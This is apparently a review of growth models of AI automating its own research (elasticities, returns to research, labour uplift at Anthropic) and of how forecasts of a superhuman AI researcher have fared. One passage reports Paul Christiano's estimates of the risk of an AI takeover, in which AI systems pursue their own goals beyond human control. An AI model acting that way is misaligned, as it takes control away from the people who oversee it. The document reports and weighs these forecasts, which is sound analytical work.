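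The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the number of components on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That finding is compatible with a high $r$, so it doesn't rule out a software feedback loop. Over roughly 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which implies an $r$ of around 5. Ideas can get much harder to find even while each doubling of research produces several doublings of the technology. Chip progress still didn't become explosive, because better chips did not supply a proportional increase in chip researchers.

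### The steps that stay slow

The loop in the basic model requires AI to do all of the research. If people or machines still have to do some of it at the old speed, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and $s$ is how many times faster that work gets. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold gives an overall speed-up of $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or 3.6x. Making that 80% instantaneous gives only 5x. After the tenfold speed-up, the other 20% of the work takes up 71% of the new total time, so speeding it up has a larger effect than before. Doubling its speed raises the overall speed-up from 3.6x to 5.6x.

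Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mixture of steps, but researchers can change the mixture. If analysis takes almost no time and experiments stay slow, they can analyse each experiment more thoroughly and run fewer of them. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is how much the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. If a researcher's wage doubles relative to the price of compute, a developer with $\sigma = 2$ will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with $\sigma = 0.5$ will use only 1.4 times as much.

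The standard formula for combining labour $L$ and compute $K$ with equal weights is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If compute stays at 1 while labour grows from 1, output is capped only when $\sigma$ is below 1. In that case the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and output approaches $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

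| Elasticity | Research output with 10x labour | With 1,000x labour | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | None |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in the lower three rows. The elasticity matters most when labour has grown enormously, as it would after full automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed compute, even a million AI researchers can't produce much more than double the original research output.

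### Estimates of substitution between labour and compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek by looking at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover 27 combinations of company and year between 2014 and 2024.

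The two specifications gave opposite answers about whether compute and researchers can substitute for each other. In the first, the research input is raw compute. The companies shifted strongly towards compute as its relative price fell, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than computing got cheaper, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

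The condition for a software feedback loop to sustain itself depends on which estimate is right. If labour can replace compute, the loop can sustain itself whenever $r$ exceeds 1. If it can't, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. But with a negative $\beta$, human researchers alone would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

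Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the companies don't report research compute by year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated almost the reverse for that year, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of R&D compute spending. A fixed ratio also implies that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. They also inferred many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

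Their second specification also shows a way around the bottleneck. If a run a thousandth of the size is enough to predict how a method will perform at full scale, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Human researchers already rely on such predictions. AI that was better at choosing and interpreting small experiments would relax the limit without more chips, but not for methods that can be tested only at full scale.

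### From code output to the pace of progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of research staff. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code shows that even this is hard to infer from a large, visible change. He starts from the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

If the elasticity between code and other work is 1, output is the square root of code times other work. Eight times the code with no change in the rest therefore gives $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8x. One might expect another elasticity to change this a great deal, but it doesn't:

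| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

When code can't easily replace other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could have produced eight times the code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. When code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel. Anthropic could test the middle columns by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

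The quality of the code is a more serious uncertainty. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is 4.4x and the uplift is 2.1x. One of Kwa's METR colleagues suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it worth very little, which would reduce the uplift to 1.6x. Kwa also assumes that people allocate their time efficiently, but they may write code with AI partly because it is more fun. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code. His central guess is about 2.5x.

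A 2.8x uplift in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by much less than 2.8x, for two reasons. First, research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb in which research speed rises with labour uplift to the power of 0.55 if compute is unchanged, so a 2.8x uplift makes research 1.8 times as fast. Second, better software is only part of AI progress. If software accounted for half of the earlier pace and growth in training compute for the other half, making software progress 1.8 times as fast would raise the overall pace to only 1.4 times its earlier level.

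Working backwards through the same steps shows why a modest rise in the overall pace implies a large labour uplift. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they stress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions above, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of nearly 5x. Both this and the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls are high, but the estimate based on METR's assessment is well below the staff's.

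### How far a software loop could go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models software progress from the point where AI can replace every human AI researcher, and assumes that hardware stays fixed from then on. Its results depend mainly on three inputs, for which Forethought uses ranges. The first is how much faster software progress becomes at that point (2x to 32x). The second is $r$, the returns to software research (0.4 to 3.6 at the start). The third is how far software efficiency can improve before it reaches a ceiling (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). Returns shrink as software nears the ceiling, so growth eventually slows even if $r$ starts well above 1.

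Forethought sampled many random combinations of these inputs and estimates a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would fit into one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, counting both hardware and software.

A simplified version without a ceiling shows why the starting speed matters so much. Suppose software efficiency has been growing 3x a year and effective compute 10x a year, so three years of progress multiplies effective compute by 1,000. The table uses the two cases worked out earlier.

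| Initial speed-up in software progress | Time for a 1,000-fold gain if $r = 1.2$ | If $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 28 months | 63 months |
| 8x | 7 months | 16 months |
| 32x | 2 months | 4 months |

With an initial speed-up of 32x, three years of progress takes only a few months, even though $r$ is below 1 and the pace is already falling. If the initial speed-up is 2x, it takes more than a year in both cases. The debate about whether $r$ exceeds 1 can therefore distract from the size of the initial speed-up, which is equally uncertain.

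The ceiling matters more for the larger claims. Ten years of progress at 10x a year adds up to ten orders of magnitude, which is impossible if the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away. Forethought's range is based partly on a comparison with how efficiently people learn, and partly on a guess about how much better than people a machine could be.

The bottom row also shows a weakness of these equations, which assume that each gain feeds back immediately. A frontier training run takes months, so a developer couldn't complete many generations of models in two months. Some improvements, such as faster inference software or better tools for agents, don't need a new pretraining run, but they are unlikely to produce the whole thousandfold gain.

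### Is the loop self-sustaining now?

AI hasn't yet replaced all researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present loop instead. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human labour or compute. In their model this requires

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{returns to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{capability to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{efficiency to capability}} > 1$$

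The second term is the proportional rise in research effort per extra ECI point, and the third is how many ECI points a given gain in efficiency brings. They set $r$ at 1 because efficiency and research input have both grown about 3x a year. From public data on training compute, they estimate the third term at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, or raise it by about 15% per point.

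They estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. In spring 2026, staff reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, so the loop would fade unless outside inputs kept growing.

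Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, and labour uplift exceeds the rise in total research effort, so 9% is a generous estimate. But the threshold is equally uncertain. If efficiency has been growing 10x a year instead of 3x, as Epoch AI guesses for all of training, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the effect of each point was probably rising. The doubling from 6x to 12x that staff reported in autumn 2026 would have met the 15% threshold on its own only if the models had gained 4.5 points or less over the same period.

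In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop differently, requiring AI to improve in two ways at once. AI must learn to do more kinds of research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also use less compute per task, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each requirement has its own version of $r$, and the smaller one determines whether growth accelerates.

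Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both above 1. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which it was in 80% of draws.

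The capability figure may be less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, using a doubling time of 131 days, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks implied a doubling time of about 5 months at the 50% success threshold, which would barely change his result. At the 80% threshold, they implied 19 months, which would lower the capability figure to about 0.8, below the level needed. The OpenAI data are too rough to settle this, but they show that progress on benchmarks could exaggerate how quickly people stop being a bottleneck.

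### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept that AI is speeding up research and still expect the effect to run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen if AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose a system needs two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total compute by just under half. Progress looks self-sustaining at first and then stalls, a pattern they call a growth spurt. A part can also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use.

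AI is most useful where results are easy to check, so it may exhaust the gains there first and leave the problems where it helps least. The results on METR's NanoGPT test fit this pattern, although newer models did better on it than older ones. Better models can solve more problems, so a stall at one level of capability need not be permanent.

A second reason for doubt is that some of the largest past innovations helped more as training runs grew, so estimates of $r$ from a period when compute grew rapidly may be too high for a period of fixed hardware. This objection applies to every model in which software improves while hardware stays fixed. It matters less for forecasts of the next few years, because developers are still adding chips quickly, but it becomes more important if money or power runs short.

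A third possibility is that the loop works only for a narrow range of tasks. AI might quickly get better at optimizing AI software, and at related work such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at tasks that depend on scarce data or human judgment. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without the economy as a whole doing so. Fields where answers are easy to check could still see large advances.

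The fixed-compute models leave out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't, but each round requires customers to pay and suppliers to build. Local opposition can also interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

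These arguments are much stronger against growth that accelerates for many years than against a year or two of unusually fast progress. In almost any realistic model, some fixed input eventually limits growth. But an elasticity of 0.8 still allows research output to rise sixteenfold before compute becomes the limit, and software can improve enormously even while its rate of improvement falls.

### Measured inputs and guesses

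The equations are precise, but many of the numbers that go into them aren't:

| Input | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in staff | Company headcounts, 2x to 3x a year | Researchers and other staff counted together |
| Capability gained per unit of training compute | Fitted to public models | Little compute data since 2024 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Several estimates, mostly 3x to 10x a year | Methods disagree, and recent data are scarce |
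| Effect of AI on research output | Staff surveys and code counts | Neither measures finished research |
| Substitution between labour and compute | Estimates of 2.58 and about zero | Research compute largely assumed |
| Duplication of effort ($\lambda$) | Assumed | Hard to separate from $\beta$ |
| Share of research spending used to run AI | No public figure | Needed to weight AI labour |
| Distance to the ceiling on efficiency | Guess | No accepted theory |

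Researchers can estimate $r$ without knowing $\lambda$, but they need $\lambda$ to estimate how fast an acceleration would be. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before if $\lambda$ is 0.6, but 97% as long if $\lambda$ is 0.3. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

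Developers could easily supply some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want to know what share of research spending goes on running AI. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but has not disclosed the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect these models, or from 0.3% to 30%, which would make AI labour one of the company's largest research inputs.

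## Forecasts and their record

Forecasters have to guess the inputs that growth models lack, but they can combine benchmarks, surveys, experiments and personal judgment into a single date or probability. The result is no more reliable than the evidence behind it, and forecasters may agree only because they read the same report. In November 2026, for example, METR's assessment of Anthropic led some well-known forecasters to change their forecasts by years within a week.

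### AI Futures' new date

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

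In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

The biggest reason for the change was the size of AI's contribution at Anthropic. On METR's central figures, AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But if AI still caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be 1.2x at the low end of METR's plausible range for the overall pace and 2.1x at the high end.

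The group used several methods to turn this into a date:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
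| Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software feedback loop sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely on many of the same sources, including Anthropic's staff surveys, Claude's ratings of how automated the work is, and METR's estimate of the pace.

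The last method also treats 1.7x as a fact. Suppose a model gives a 4% chance that AI's contribution is at least that large, and METR's findings are five times as likely if it is than if it isn't. The findings then raise that chance to only about 17% (0.20/1.16), whereas discarding every slower run raises it to 100%. The forecasters reasonably reply that the surprise also casts doubt on their model. They looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

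Much depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret the results. In the median run that reaches 1.7x, AI already matches a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was much less optimistic in spring 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that AI's taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He thought it was at least several years from matching top experts at the current rate. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which agents abandoned good ideas, supports his view.

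### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto that month. Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces them. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He also saw some risk within six to 12 months, but stressed that any number is a subjective opinion.

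In an interview covered in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had also raised, over two months, his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, with low confidence.

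In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures don't directly contradict the one in three, because people could build such a system and keep control of it. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The definitions differ, but he clearly expects powerful AI much sooner now than he did then.

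One of his reasons is progress on a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. The odds of success rose at least 33-fold in a year, equivalent to almost eightfold in seven months. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the odds rose only about threefold in seven months. Freelance jobs come with a written brief, which may explain part of the difference.

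His other main example is mathematics, where he says AI achieved more in October than the field had in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he concedes that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on compute. This seriously weakens the comparison, because a program can check a proof without training a new model. He expects progress to slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years.

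Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these warnings come from a small circle of people, and that even within it, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Mowshowitz, who shares many of their concerns, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report.

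### Later dates and expected slowdowns

Larger panels give much later dates, partly because they answer different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100.

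Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions on general AI. The easier one requires a single system that passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests. The harder one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the harder milestone even if AI had already taken over all AI research.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date or chance |
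|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2031 (median) |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
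| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

Greenblatt's median comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Both panels answered before METR's report came out, so their forecast dates may have changed since.

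Other forecasters expect the trend to slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on growth in compute, so both slow together. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, it finds that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% success seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Toby Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The experiments in which new methods helped more at larger scale support this view. But spending on compute was still growing quickly in late 2026, so the slowdown these forecasters describe has had little chance to begin.

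### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", the scenario that Kokotajlo and his coauthors published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and other members of the team had later dates, according to coauthor Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, though critics often treat it as a prediction for 2027. A fair assessment therefore depends more on its intermediate predictions than on whether everything happens on time.

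| What the grader checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Events predicted for mid-2025, checked that autumn | About one month late |
| Measured quantities for 2025, overall | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| AI's boost to research, in the same grading | 17% of the prediction |
| Revenue of leading developers | 80% of the prediction at first, later above it |
| AI's boost to the pace of progress, November 2026 | Five months ahead |
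| Length of real research tasks, autumn 2026 | Less than a hundredth of the prediction |

The first grade comes from the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027*, which warns that these were the easiest predictions to check. The next three come from AI Futures' own grading and later comments on it. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction and gives little information about what AI can do in practice.

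The two grades for AI's boost to research are hard to reconcile. The estimated boost went from a sixth of the prediction to five months ahead of schedule in less than a year. Either AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026, or one of the estimates is badly wrong. The two estimates also come from different methods, and the second depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The last grade comes from Naam. The original forecast was that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The forecasters had warned that AI's performance on real tasks might lag behind its performance on benchmarks.

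### Too fast in 2025, too slow in 2026

Greenblatt's forecasts have missed in both directions. At the start of 2025, he thought there was a good case for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days over the next two years.

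That proved too slow. METR's November estimate is a doubling every 110 days, and by spring 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability for the same date to just under 30%, slightly above where he had started. He explained that he had underestimated how well AI would do on programming tasks that are easy to check, where it can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

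According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that AI was making research engineering 1.6 times as fast by April. If that holds for all research labour, the rule of thumb in Kwa's analysis gives an overall speed-up of about 1.15x, which fits his forecast. METR's central figures suggest that the forecast was too low, but they don't prove it. If Anthropic's true speed-up is the 1.4x that Ord calculates, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1.3x, the top of Greenblatt's range.

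METR's staff probably underestimated the trend too. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen of them on average gave a 68% chance that the best 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the best time horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed 32 hours in July. METR can't confirm this with its older tasks. The staff had foreseen that problem and gave about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

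The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. The panel's date of 2050 could still be right, because benchmark scores can rise much faster than AI's ability to replace professionals.

Claims about messy work have more often been too optimistic. In spring 2025, Marcus and Davis mocked a prediction that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest intellectual tasks longer than an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 23% of research tasks of two to four hours. Marcus and Davis were closer to the truth, though the prediction was vague enough for its defenders to dispute that comparison.

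The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 before "AI 2027" came out. The group then switched to a narrower milestone, the point at which a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, three months before the jump to 2027. Updating often on new evidence is sensible, but swings this large suggest that each date depends heavily on the latest few models.

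### Why the dates move so much

Greenblatt's 2025 forecast shows how sensitive these dates are. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. Reaching one month of work, or about 160 hours, takes

$$\log_2\frac{160 \times 60}{25} \approx 8.6 \text{ doublings}$$

That takes four years at 170 days each, or about two years and three months at 96 days each. Greenblatt gave the faster outcome a 25% chance.

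The forecast dates spread further apart if the doubling time changes. The next table shows when the 80% horizon would reach 160 hours, starting in October 2026 with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months. The first column of dates uses a starting horizon of nine hours, which benchmark scores imply for OpenAI's models, and the second uses Naam's figure of 16 minutes on real research tasks.

| Each doubling takes | Starting from 9 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
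|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| The same time | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | Spring 2028 | January 2031 |

Few available measurements are precise enough to detect a 10% change in the doubling time, yet over nine doublings a change that size moves the forecast date by a year or more. The choice of starting point matters about as much. Two forecasters who accept the same recent data can therefore disagree by three years.

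Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI training with the computation done by human brains, was close to right about spending and chip prices. But it assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at the first rate and 59,000-fold at the second.

### Pauses and missed dates

AI Futures' prediction applies only if nobody substantially slows development, and developers have already begun to slow it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Amodei called for a slower pace while METR was still inside Anthropic. The company later delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If Anthropic's index rises more slowly in early 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether AI has stopped helping or the company has trained less.

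Longer waits would have much larger effects. If a developer followed Amodei's advice and waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model in research, five generations of models would take an extra 10 to 15 months. If a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumed no slowdown, an arrival in late 2028 could then be consistent with it. But forecasters could use the same assumption to excuse a forecast that was wrong. They could reduce this problem by publishing the chance of a slowdown and the delay they expect from it, along with their dates.

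Intermediate predictions can provide an earlier test. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If Claude's share is still close to 26% that summer and Anthropic has kept training at its usual rate, the short forecasts will look much weaker.

A single missed date is weaker evidence against a forecaster. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* argues that people who give a real chance of upheaval in 2027 should lose some but not all of their credibility if nothing happens. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a one-in-three chance while the other gives it 3%. The first forecaster's share of that trust should fall from 50% to 41% if the event doesn't happen, and rise to 92% if it does.
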